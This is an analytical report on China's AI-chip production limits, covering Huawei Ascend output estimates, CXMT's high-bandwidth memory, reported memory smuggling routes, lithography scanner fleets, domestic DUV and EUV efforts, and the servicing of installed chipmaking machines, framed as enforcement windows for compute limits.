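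In the other rows, the figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. The smuggling estimate is the weakest. Epoch AI made it by assuming that unusual revenue growth at two distributors of Samsung chips came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte, and warned that the result is highly speculative. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but both press reports may be based on the same internal Huawei plans.

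This uncertainty doesn't change the comparison with Nvidia much. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. It attributes the gap to two factors, Nvidia's larger supply of usable HBM (what remains after manufacturing losses) and the greater computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times.

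Memory therefore accounts for less and less of the difference in compute. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it would still produce only a ninth as much compute, even if SMIC could make enough processor dies. That ratio depends on Epoch AI's guess that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra chip will carry 256 gigabytes. Early reports put it at about a terabyte, which would make Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte far smaller.

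Huawei's position looks better when measured by memory bandwidth. On that measure, its chips with domestic memory amount to 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

Epoch AI also estimates Huawei's output in an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese firms process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. This is a rough estimate for a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. Some analysts expect China to reach only 1.4 million wafers a month by 2030, which would lower the estimate to 8 to 13 million H100e.

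### CXMT's progress

Epoch AI made these estimates before the October reports about CXMT's yields. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to start limited production by the end of 2026. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests, and it will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. CXMT is going ahead anyway because its customers can't get enough advanced memory elsewhere.

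Tom's Hardware reported that no Chinese company could produce HBM in volume as of late November 2026. Equipping 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 would take nearly a million working stacks, so Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM that year is probably too high. Yet Huawei has delivered 950DTs with memory from an unnamed supplier. CXMT has supplied Huawei with samples of the older HBM3, so it may be making more of it than outsiders know. If it isn't, many of the 950DTs contain foreign memory.

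Earlier reports of Chinese breakthroughs in HBM are also a reason for caution. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, two years ahead of expectations. XMC began building an HBM line in early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line produces anything. People familiar with CXMT estimate that it is three to five years behind the leaders, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

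Still, a low yield isn't unusual at the start of production, and going from 25 to 50 percent would double CXMT's output of HBM from the same number of wafers. The company has three factories that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley expects its total capacity to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15 percent of the world's DRAM, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). A Shanghai plant for stacking and packaging HBM was due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that Alibaba's chip division and the chip designer Cambricon could be using CXMT's HBM3E in commercial products in 2027.

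CXMT can probably afford to expand HBM production, since it made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But that profit comes from ordinary DRAM, on which its gross margin was about 85 percent in the first half of the year. When CXMT moves a wafer to HBM, where it wastes three stacks out of four, it gives up a DRAM sale at that margin. The prospectus for its share sale lists no HBM project. Beijing may have to pay CXMT, or order it, to expand HBM as quickly as SemiAnalysis expects.

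unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to present a new HBM design with 4,096 data connections, twice the number in HBM4, at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) puts the design's density of data connections at twice that of Samsung's and SK hynix's current products. The manufacturer would bond five whole wafers together, copper to copper, before cutting them into stacks. Export controls don't cover the machines for this kind of bonding. But a manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't remove the bad dies first. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer were good, only 59 percent of the five-layer stacks would be, even with perfect bonding. Huawei hasn't said who would make the memory, or whether anyone can make it in quantity.

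### Smuggled memory

Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves. These claims come from The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which drew on interviews with smugglers and Huawei customers. Both Korean companies say they follow export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

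*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises one smuggling route. A smuggler runs a company that designs processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to these processors, and the packages go to Hong Kong as low-end chips under the exemption in the 2024 rule. Couriers take them into mainland China in luggage and cars. Workshops there heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp.

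Brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia chips and surplus stock from cancelled projects, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026).

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a stack of HBM3E now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that the whole chip sells for around $20,000. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* estimates that the memory for an accelerator with six to eight stacks would cost $24,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI puts the price of a complete Nvidia B300, a far more powerful chip, at roughly $40,000. Smuggled memory therefore removes most of a Chinese chip's price advantage, though buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips may pay anyway.

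Nobody knows how much memory is smuggled. TechRadar points out that the report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no figures for volumes or seizures. South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, around a third of them in strategic goods such as chips. If that third were all HBM, which is very unlikely, it would be about 470,000 stacks at $400 each or 47,000 at $4,000. The 80,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate of chips using smuggled memory would need 320,000 stacks.

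The price rise also means that estimate may be too high. Epoch AI's figure of $15 a gigabyte comes to about $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, which fits last year's price but is less than a tenth of the new one. If the distributors' customers were paying much more than $15 a gigabyte by 2026, the same revenue represents much less memory. But Huawei would be unlikely to plan a flagship chip around foreign HBM unless it expected to get a lot of it, or expected to sell few of the chips.

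Very large-scale smuggling seems implausible. Epoch AI considers a case where Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms supply to it. Huawei's output would rise to roughly 11 million H100e, about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and around $300 billion or more at the broker's price. Smugglers would also have to divert it from a world market that is already short of HBM. Transport is probably a smaller obstacle than finding suppliers, because a courier could carry a valuable quantity in a suitcase.

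Washington could make this route harder by counting the memory in a package as well as the processor. The November 2026 rule does not appear to do so. Its new restrictions on data centres leave out the export-control entry that covers HBM, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) shows. The rule does tighten the checks that packaging firms must make on chips from designers without American approval, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But these checks concern advanced logic chips, so a smuggler could probably avoid them by using a processor made with old manufacturing technology.

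### Chips with slower memory

Huawei can also design chips that don't need HBM. The Ascend 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but moves only 1.6 terabytes of data a second, compared with 4 terabytes for the 950DT. Tom's Hardware describes its memory as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, because in a purported image of the chip the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM. The timing is also consistent with LPDDR, since Huawei was making the 950PR in volume early in 2026, when CXMT had plenty of LPDDR and hardly any HBM.

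The effect of slower memory depends on what the chip is doing. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). The chip reads the model's weights from memory in both stages, but it uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens in prefill and for only one token per user in decode.

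Both versions of the 950 can perform about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. To keep its processor busy, a 950PR must perform 625 operations for every byte it reads, and a 950DT must perform 250. Each weight takes up one byte and each token uses it for two operations, so the 950PR needs to handle about 313 tokens at a time and the 950DT about 125. A prompt of a few thousand tokens far exceeds both numbers, so the two chips should process it about equally fast. In decode, when the chip generates one token at a time for each user, an operator would have to serve over 300 users at once to keep a 950PR busy. Even that many would not be enough, because the chip must also read a separate record of each user's conversation. When memory is the limit, the 950PR runs at 40 percent of the speed of the 950DT.

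Training falls between prefill and decode. It processes many tokens together, as prefill does, but it also reads and writes large amounts of intermediate results. Developers increasingly train models by having them generate long answers and rewarding the good ones, and generating those answers is decode. Tom's Hardware says that training-class chips still need HBM. Huawei seems to agree, since it intends its large 950DT systems mainly for training. Those systems were still in testing in early December, with volume deliveries due around the end of the year.

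A chip's H100e rating ignores its memory, so a 950PR and a 950DT count the same, at half an H100e each. Yet DeepSeek's published figures put the 950DT at 30 to 40 percent of the speed of Nvidia's B200 in inference (running a finished model), and Chinese media comparing public test data placed it slightly above the H200. The tests may have differed, and DeepSeek is a large Ascend customer, but a chip that counts as half an H100 can apparently outperform one when memory bandwidth matters most. A ban on HBM can therefore make a country's chips much less useful without reducing its H100e total, so it would not keep the country within a compute limit set in H100e.

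Huawei may be planning to use slower memory again after the 950PR, though Epoch AI saw no sign of this in Huawei's plans. Huawei has since announced an Ascend 960PR for the third quarter of 2027, with 192 gigabytes of memory and 2.4 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Unwire.hk calls this memory HBM, but its bandwidth per gigabyte is exactly the same as the 950PR's and well under half the 960DT's. If Huawei does use the slower memory, it will need more processor dies from SMIC for each gigabyte of scarce HBM it saves, and the shortage could shift from memory to dies.

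### Buffer, replacement time and window

The buffer for the 2024 ban was about two years, while replacement will probably take three to four years from the ban. Epoch AI estimates that foreign HBM supplied 380,000 H100e of Huawei's 2026 output and Chinese HBM supplied 120,000. Chinese HBM would have to supply 500,000 H100e to replace the foreign memory. If it grows steadily from 120,000 in 2026 to 1 million in 2028, it will pass that level in late 2027, but CXMT's poor yields and uncertain 2026 output could easily add a year. That leaves an enforcement window of one to two years, starting around the end of 2026.

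With 43 percent of 880,000 H100e at stake, the formula for the compute withheld gives a loss of 380,000 to 760,000 H100e. Since Chinese supply grows gradually during the window, the real loss would be about half of that, or roughly two and a half to five months of Huawei's 2026 production. This estimate counts only the loss relative to 2026 production. Huawei's production might have grown faster without the ban, by an amount that depends on how many dies SMIC could have made.

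Huawei's total output may not fall. If it makes as many chips with slower memory in 2027 as in 2026, and Chinese HBM production grows as Epoch AI expects, Huawei would produce about 750,000 H100e without any foreign HBM. A modest amount of smuggling, or the more powerful 960PR, could make up the difference. The main effect would then be a shortage of chips suited to training and decode.

For a relative limit, the replacement time is how long China needs before it can exceed the agreed ratio. If the limit were 5 percent of American production, and Nvidia represented America and Huawei represented China, Huawei would be at about 1 percent of Nvidia's production in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. In the optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would pass 5 percent during 2029 if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, and later if Nvidia kept growing. The replacement time would therefore be around five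 years or more, and the window three years or more. Both stand-ins are imperfect, since other companies in both countries make AI chips and China also has Nvidia chips.

For a looser limit of 20 percent, the ban matters mainly in the next year or two. With as much HBM as Nvidia, Huawei could in principle have reached 37 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, though SMIC could not have supplied the dies. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would hold it to 11 percent with equal memory, so it would stay under the limit even without the ban.

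An absolute limit gives a much shorter window, and often none. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the estimated size of Grok 4's, would take about four months on just the 120,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese HBM in 2026, again at 40 percent efficiency. The window for a limit at that level has already closed, unless software problems or the difficulty of linking so many chips prevent the run. All the HBM-equipped Ascends of 2026 would need around nineteen months to reach a limit of 10²⁸ operations, which is about twenty times higher. By the end of 2028, after two more years of production on Chinese HBM, reaching it would take about five months. Denying HBM might therefore help enforce a very high absolute limit for a year or two, but not one near the size of today's largest training runs.

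Suppliers could stop more of the smuggling, or they could resume sales under an agreement so that they have something to withhold. Suppose they sold Huawei enough HBM in 2028 to double its output from 1 million to 2 million H100e a year, in shipments small enough that it could store only three months' supply. If China then broke the agreement and lost the shipments, CXMT would need about fourteen months to fill the gap, assuming its HBM output kept growing by 80 percent a year. After using up its stored supply, Huawei would be short of memory for about eleven months. Because supply would recover gradually, it would lose a little under half a million H100e of output. In the optimistic case for 2030, the same shipments would add less than a tenth to what Huawei could make with Chinese memory, so threatening to stop them would put little pressure on China.

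## New lithography machines

If Chinese memory makers expand as planned, Huawei's output will depend more on how many processor dies SMIC can print. SMIC prints them on DUV machines, mostly from ASML, which still sells some models to China. Governments could stop those sales, but the effect would depend on how many machines China already has and how soon it can build its own.

### How a scanner prints a layer

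A modern lithography machine, called a scanner, copies a pattern from a mask, a flat plate that holds the design of one layer of the chip. Light passes through the mask, and a lens shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto a patch of the photoresist that covers the wafer. The scanner sweeps the mask and the wafer past a narrow slit of light, steps to the next patch, and repeats until it has covered the wafer. A developing fluid then washes away the exposed resist, and the wafer is ready for etching. A patch, and therefore a die, can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres.

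Each layer of a chip must line up with the layers below it. The alignment error, known as overlay, is 2.5 nanometres on ASML's best immersion scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

The Rayleigh formula gives the finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the lighting, the mask and the resist, and cannot go below 0.25.

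In air, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. An immersion scanner reaches 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. With 193-nanometre light and a k₁ of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and has an aperture of 0.33, so the same k₁ gives 11 nanometres, though ASML rates these machines at 13. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter, but its pattern is only about 3.5 times finer because the aperture is a quarter of the size.

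EUV light is also much harder to make and handle. The machine produces it by vaporising tin droplets with a laser. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

### Multi-patterning

The "7 nanometres" in the name of a process no longer describes any feature on the chip. In TSMC's 7-nanometre process, the closest wires have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. That is half the smallest half-pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure, so TSMC uses multi-patterning to make the wires.

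One method splits the lines between two masks. The factory prints and etches every other line, then prints the lines in between. The second set has to land almost exactly midway between the first, so an overlay error of a few nanometres can ruin the chip. Another method prints the lines once, coats their sides with a thin film and strips away the original lines, which leaves two narrow walls for each line. This avoids aligning a second set of lines but adds deposition and etching steps, and extra exposures to cut the lines to length. Repeating the process turns each printed line into four. TSMC began selling 7-nanometre chips made with immersion scanners in 2018, two years before it used EUV for 5-nanometre chips.

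A layer that needs three exposures takes three times as much scanner time as a layer that needs one. More steps also mean more defects. If each added step spoiled 1 percent of the dies, twenty added steps would spoil 18 percent. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that making 5-nanometre chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Since lithography is about 30 percent of the total cost, the whole process would cost only around 20 percent more, not counting the chips lost to lower yields.

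SMIC has followed this route from its 7-nanometre process, N+2, to N+3, which Epoch AI places in the 5-to-7-nanometre class. Patel and his co-authors expected N+3 to have more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI estimates 113 million, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects N+4 to reach 137 million, and thinks going further with DUV would require increasingly complicated multi-patterning.

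### How many machines China has

The most common figure, about 1,400 machines, comes from Shen Bo, ASML's China president, who gave it to a Chinese news site in November 2023. It is three years old and covers every type of lithography machine. It also includes metrology machines, which measure patterns but don't print them, as the title of TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) shows. ASML did not break the figure down. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* presumed that fewer than 600 of the machines were for lithography. The 600 in that headline was actually ASML's planned yearly output of DUV machines for the whole world, a mistranslation the site later corrected.

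The other, more recent figure comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which reports that more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories. It doesn't name a source for this count or say whether the count includes dry machines, the older kind that works without water.

Other evidence suggests that 300 is about right for immersion scanners alone. The AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That is too few to include dry machines, because ASML sells more dry machines than immersion scanners and China bought most of the dry ones in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The committee also found that most of ASML's immersion scanners went to China in 2024. ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year, so China must have received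 at least 65. IO+ adds that Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, enough for about 145 immersion scanners at $90 million each. After adjusting for the overlap in 2024 and adding scanners bought before 2021, the total is about 300. Japan's Nikon has also sold immersion scanners to China, but probably few in recent years, since ASML had 98.7 percent of the world market in 2024.

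These scanners belong to many companies, and most of them make ordinary chips. Patel and colleagues heard that SMIC had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners in September 2023, with more on order. Nobody has published a reliable count since.

ASML still sells to China, though these sales are shrinking. Tom's Hardware reports that China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. The share fell to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Export rules bar only some Chinese companies from buying advanced immersion scanners. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) objected to ASML's plan to start shipping another immersion model, the NXT:1965i, to China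 by the end of the year. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would stop such sales.

### What a ban on new machines would cap

The number of scanners in a factory sets an upper bound on the wafers it can process:

wafers per month = N × r × 720 × u / L

Here N is the number of scanners, r the number of wafers each exposes per hour, 720 the hours in a month, u the share of time the scanners are running, and L the number of exposures each wafer needs. Patel and his co-authors assumed 165 wafers an hour, half of what ASML claims for its fastest model of that series, and 60 exposures per wafer. With 15 scanners, this gives 29,700 wafers a month, which matches their estimate of 30,000 for SMIC's first 7-nanometre factory. That assumes the scanners never stop. If they run 80 percent of the time, the factory can process about 24,000 wafers a month, or 1,600 per scanner.

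A wafer has room for about 143 dies of the size used in the Ascend 950. At the 45 percent yield calculated earlier for that die size, 64 work, enough for 32 chips with two dies each. If one package in five fails, 26 chips remain, equal to about 13 H100e. One scanner could therefore support roughly 240,000 H100e a year. A much worse process, with 120 exposures per wafer and a 15 percent yield, would cut this to about 40,000.

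The table shows how many immersion scanners SMIC would need for different levels of output.

| Yearly output | Moderate process | Poor process |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 million H100e (Huawei's estimated 2026 output) | 4 | 22 |
| 5 million (5 percent of Nvidia's estimated 2028 output) | 20 | 123 |
| 15 million (Huawei in 2030, optimistic case) | 61 | 369 |
| 20 million (20 percent of Nvidia's estimated 2028 output) | 82 | 491 |

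Even with a poor process, SMIC probably has enough scanners for Huawei's current production. Phone processors and other chips need scanner time too, but the government could put AI chips first. A ban on new machines would cap how far production could grow, but it would not reduce what SMIC can make today.

China has perhaps 300 immersion scanners, and SMIC could expand production at its most advanced process by converting some of those now making simpler chips. The AI Futures Project argues that China cannot expand this production without imports or good domestic scanners, which would be right if SMIC's advanced lines are full and it cannot take scanners from other factories. Conversion would be slow, because not every model is accurate enough for heavy multi-patterning and SMIC would also need more machines for etching, deposition and measurement. Still, in the moderate case, SMIC would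 need only a fifth of the national fleet to reach the optimistic output for 2030.

Memory makers need scanners too. If we assume each DRAM wafer takes ten immersion exposures, CXMT would need about 21 more scanners to grow from 300,000 wafers a month to the 500,000 that Morgan Stanley expects by 2028. Because HBM is the scarcer part, a ban on new scanners might limit Chinese AI chip production more through CXMT than through SMIC.

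Smuggling would help much less with lithography scanners than it does with memory, because a scanner can weigh 180 tons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*.

### Chinese immersion scanners

A working prototype shows that a design can produce the right light or print a few wafers. A machine in production prints saleable wafers every day, at a known speed and yield. A fleet is enough of those machines to supply factories. News reports of Chinese breakthroughs often fail to distinguish between these stages. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that China made its well-known 7-nanometre chips on ASML DUV machines it had stockpiled before the restrictions.

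The oldest Chinese effort belongs to Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which the state set up in 2002 to build DUV scanners. In December 2023, a shareholder announced that SMEE had made a 28-nanometre immersion scanner, the SSA800-10W, but soon deleted the post. Tom's Hardware reports that no factory has ever used the machine, so it is a prototype at best. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract for a machine with a similar model number, which revived rumours about the SSA800, but the specification was for a much older type with a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres.

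Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei, started twenty years later and seems to have got further. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28-nanometre immersion scanner and hoped to use it on production lines from 2027. The newspaper compared it to the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2008. SMIC could use such a machine to make 7-nanometre chips with multi-patterning, but only if the machine's overlay is accurate enough. Nobody outside the project knows whether it is.

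In July 2026, a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE and begun producing immersion scanners (Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The plan is to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Potkin's source said that the machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. The "mass production" in the headlines therefore refers to building scanners, not to using them to make chips for sale. Japanese suppliers still provide many critical parts, and their delays have limited the number of scanners built this year.

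Chinese chipmakers have usually avoided domestic scanners because ASML's give them higher yields and more wafers per hour. Domestic machines accounted for just 18 percent of China's lithography purchases in 2025, mostly for packaging and older chips, compared with over 40 percent for etching and deposition. Beijing's requirement that new factories buy half of their equipment at home now gives Aishengna customers even if its scanners are poor. Aishengna also needs these customers because toolmakers rely on data from real production to find and fix faults.

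A domestic scanner can be useful without matching ASML's. Patel and his co-authors thought that only about 40 of the 60 exposures in SMIC's 7-nanometre process were critical. If domestic machines handled the other 20, each ASML scanner would spend a third less time on every wafer, so the same fleet could process 50% more wafers. With 50 ASML scanners, SMIC would need about 50 domestic ones running at half the speed of ASML's. At 20 a year from 2027, Aishengna could build that many by the end of 2029, but SMIC would have to get nearly all of its output.

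### The Chinese EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state project in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype, which fills almost an entire factory floor, could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). In October 2026, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)).

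The light source is one of the hardest parts to build. ASML's production machines have sources of roughly 600 watts, while a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source in Shanghai in autumn 2026 and claimed that 90 percent of it was Chinese-made. If exposure time depends only on power, a 15-watt source takes 40 times as long per wafer as a 600-watt one. Langdao Silex says it needs three to five years to reach mass production, even for low-power sources. 聯合新聞網's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟* adds that the exhibit was only a light source and that Chinese substitutes for the remaining parts are less stable than imported ones. A full machine also needs mirrors, wafer stages and masks of matching quality.

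ASML's history shows how long the later stages can take. The company shipped demonstration EUV machines between 2006 and 2008 and a full prototype in 2010, but TSMC did not start making 5-nanometre chips with EUV until 2020.

### Comparing the forecasts

The AI Futures Project forecast China's progress by assuming that it will develop each technology as fast as ASML and its customers did. For immersion scanners, it matched Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. Counting from 2007, ASML took eight years to build a scanner capable of 7-nanometre production, and TSMC took eleven to begin selling chips made with that process. Adding these gaps to 2025 gives a range of 2033–2036. A second method, which starts from SMEE's founding and its first DUV sales, widens the range to 2032–2038. For EUV, the same two methods give 2037–2044.

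| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2032–2038, 7 nm chips at commercial scale | 2037–2044, 5 nm chips at commercial scale |
| UBS, via TrendForce | 2028–2031, scanners in high volume | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | By 2030, fully domestic scanners | By 2030, pre-commercial machines |
| Epoch AI | No separate date | Advanced machines probably after 2030 |
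| Chinese government target | None reported | 2028, first working chips |

These dates conflict less than they seem to, because a country can build pre-commercial EUV machines in 2030 and still have none in commercial use in 2036. ASML's machines could have counted as pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. UBS and the AI Futures Project disagree more about immersion scanners, but UBS is forecasting the production of machines, which need not be good enough to make 7-nanometre chips.

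A forecast based on one company is weak evidence, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. ASML had to discover what worked, and tried xenon in its EUV source before switching to tin. China can skip such failed approaches and has a state fund of about $48 billion whose targets include lithography. ASML's immersion timetable also partly reflects when chipmakers wanted 7-nanometre chips, so China might go faster. But ASML worked with the world's best optics makers and chip factories, while China's suppliers and factories have less experience. The forecast also came out a month before the news about Aishengna. On balance, the early end of its range seems more likely for immersion scanners, but there is less reason to move the EUV dates much earlier.

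### Buffer, replacement time and window

For immersion scanners, the buffer is the time until growing production uses up the existing fleet's capacity. If SMIC has 50 suitable scanners, they could support about 12 million H100e a year with the moderate process and 2 million with the poor one. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million in 2028 and, in the optimistic case, 12 to 18 million in 2030. It would therefore run short of scanners in two to four years, or later if memory production grows more slowly. This assumes that SMIC can keep its machines running.

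Replacing foreign scanners would take perhaps five to nine years, since Chinese scanners could expand 7-nanometre production sometime between 2031 and 2035. That leaves a window of one to seven years, starting between about 2029 and 2031. There may be no window at all if domestic machines take over the easier layers first, or if SMIC gets scanners from other factories.

Withholding new scanners would also reduce China's compute only modestly. SMIC would hardly need the extra scanners if its manufacturing process were moderately good. It would need them much more if the process were poor, but each would then add only 40,000 H100e a year. Losing 100 scanners that it would otherwise have bought would therefore reduce output by 4 million H100e a year, about 4 percent of Nvidia's estimated output for 2028. This could help hold China to a relative limit in the early 2030s, but it would not help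 enforce an absolute limit that China's present production can already breach. As a penalty, it would take effect years after the violation.

China never had any EUV machines to fall back on, so the ban has been holding back its chips since 2019, when the Dutch government blocked the first sale. Even if the Shenzhen prototype makes chips in 2030 and China then needs only half the ten years that ASML took to get from a full prototype to commercial production, its factories would not use EUV at scale until 2035. The latest date the AI Futures Project gives is 2044. That leaves a window of about nine to eighteen years, far longer than the one for HBM.

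During that time, the ban mostly limits how much computing power China gets from each chip. With TSMC's density, a die the size of the Ascend 950's could hold about twice as many transistors, so Huawei could get up to twice the compute from the same wafers and scarce memory. In 2026 that would have raised its output from 880,000 H100e to at most 1.8 million, still under 8 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei hopes to make up for the lower density by stacking two layers of logic, which it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with stacked logic in 2030. A stacked chip would use roughly twice as much processed silicon for the same footprint, so avoiding EUV this way would increase Huawei's need for immersion scanners.

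## Servicing and spare parts for machines already installed

China probably has enough immersion scanners for its present output of AI chips, so a ban on new ones would have little effect for several years. But scanners drift out of adjustment and wear out, and their manufacturers still service many of the ones in China. If the manufacturers stopped, China could lose existing production.

### What keeps a machine running

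Chipmaking machines run day and night, and a factory loses money whenever one stops. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore keep full-time engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

Calibration corrects small drifts in a scanner's lens, its sensors and the stages that move the wafer and mask. Without it, a scanner's print quality usually declines before the machine stops working. Poor calibration does the most harm in multi-patterning. *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that industry insiders put the yield of China's advanced chips at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. If poor calibration cut that yield to 30 percent, the factory would lose as many good chips as if a quarter of its scanners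 had stopped.

The light source wears out fastest. An immersion scanner uses an excimer laser, which makes ultraviolet light by sending electrical discharges through a gas. The discharges gradually erode the electrodes inside the laser's chambers, so an engineer has to replace the chambers. These lasers fire about 6,000 pulses a second. If a laser fires half the time and a set of chambers lasts 50 billion pulses (an assumed figure), the factory needs a new set about every six months. ASML's lasers come from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton.

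Lenses last much longer, but a factory can do little if one is damaged. Germany's Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's scanners, and no customer could make a replacement.

An etcher cuts patterns with plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas that also eats away at the machine, so factories regularly replace the parts around the wafer. Other parts fail less often, such as the electrostatic chuck, which holds the wafer in place by electric charge, and the radio-frequency generator, which powers the plasma. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a draft law from June, lists both as possible chokepoints, along with deep ultraviolet light sources and optics.

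The table shows who does each job now. The last column is a rough judgement of what a Chinese factory could do if its suppliers left.

| Job | Who does it now | If the supplier left |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, inspection, simple part changes | Supplier's local engineers and factory staff | Factory staff take over quickly |
| Calibration | Supplier's engineers, with its software | Experienced staff manage, with some loss of accuracy |
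| Software updates, remote diagnosis | Supplier | Machine keeps its last version; difficult faults take longer to find |
| Light-source modules | Cymer or Gigaphoton, with ASML's engineers | Factory uses stored, third-party or Chinese modules |
| Lenses and stages | Supplier and its specialist partners | Factory takes parts from other machines |
| Wear parts in etchers | Supplier or independent parts makers | Factory fits Chinese parts or buys a Chinese etcher |

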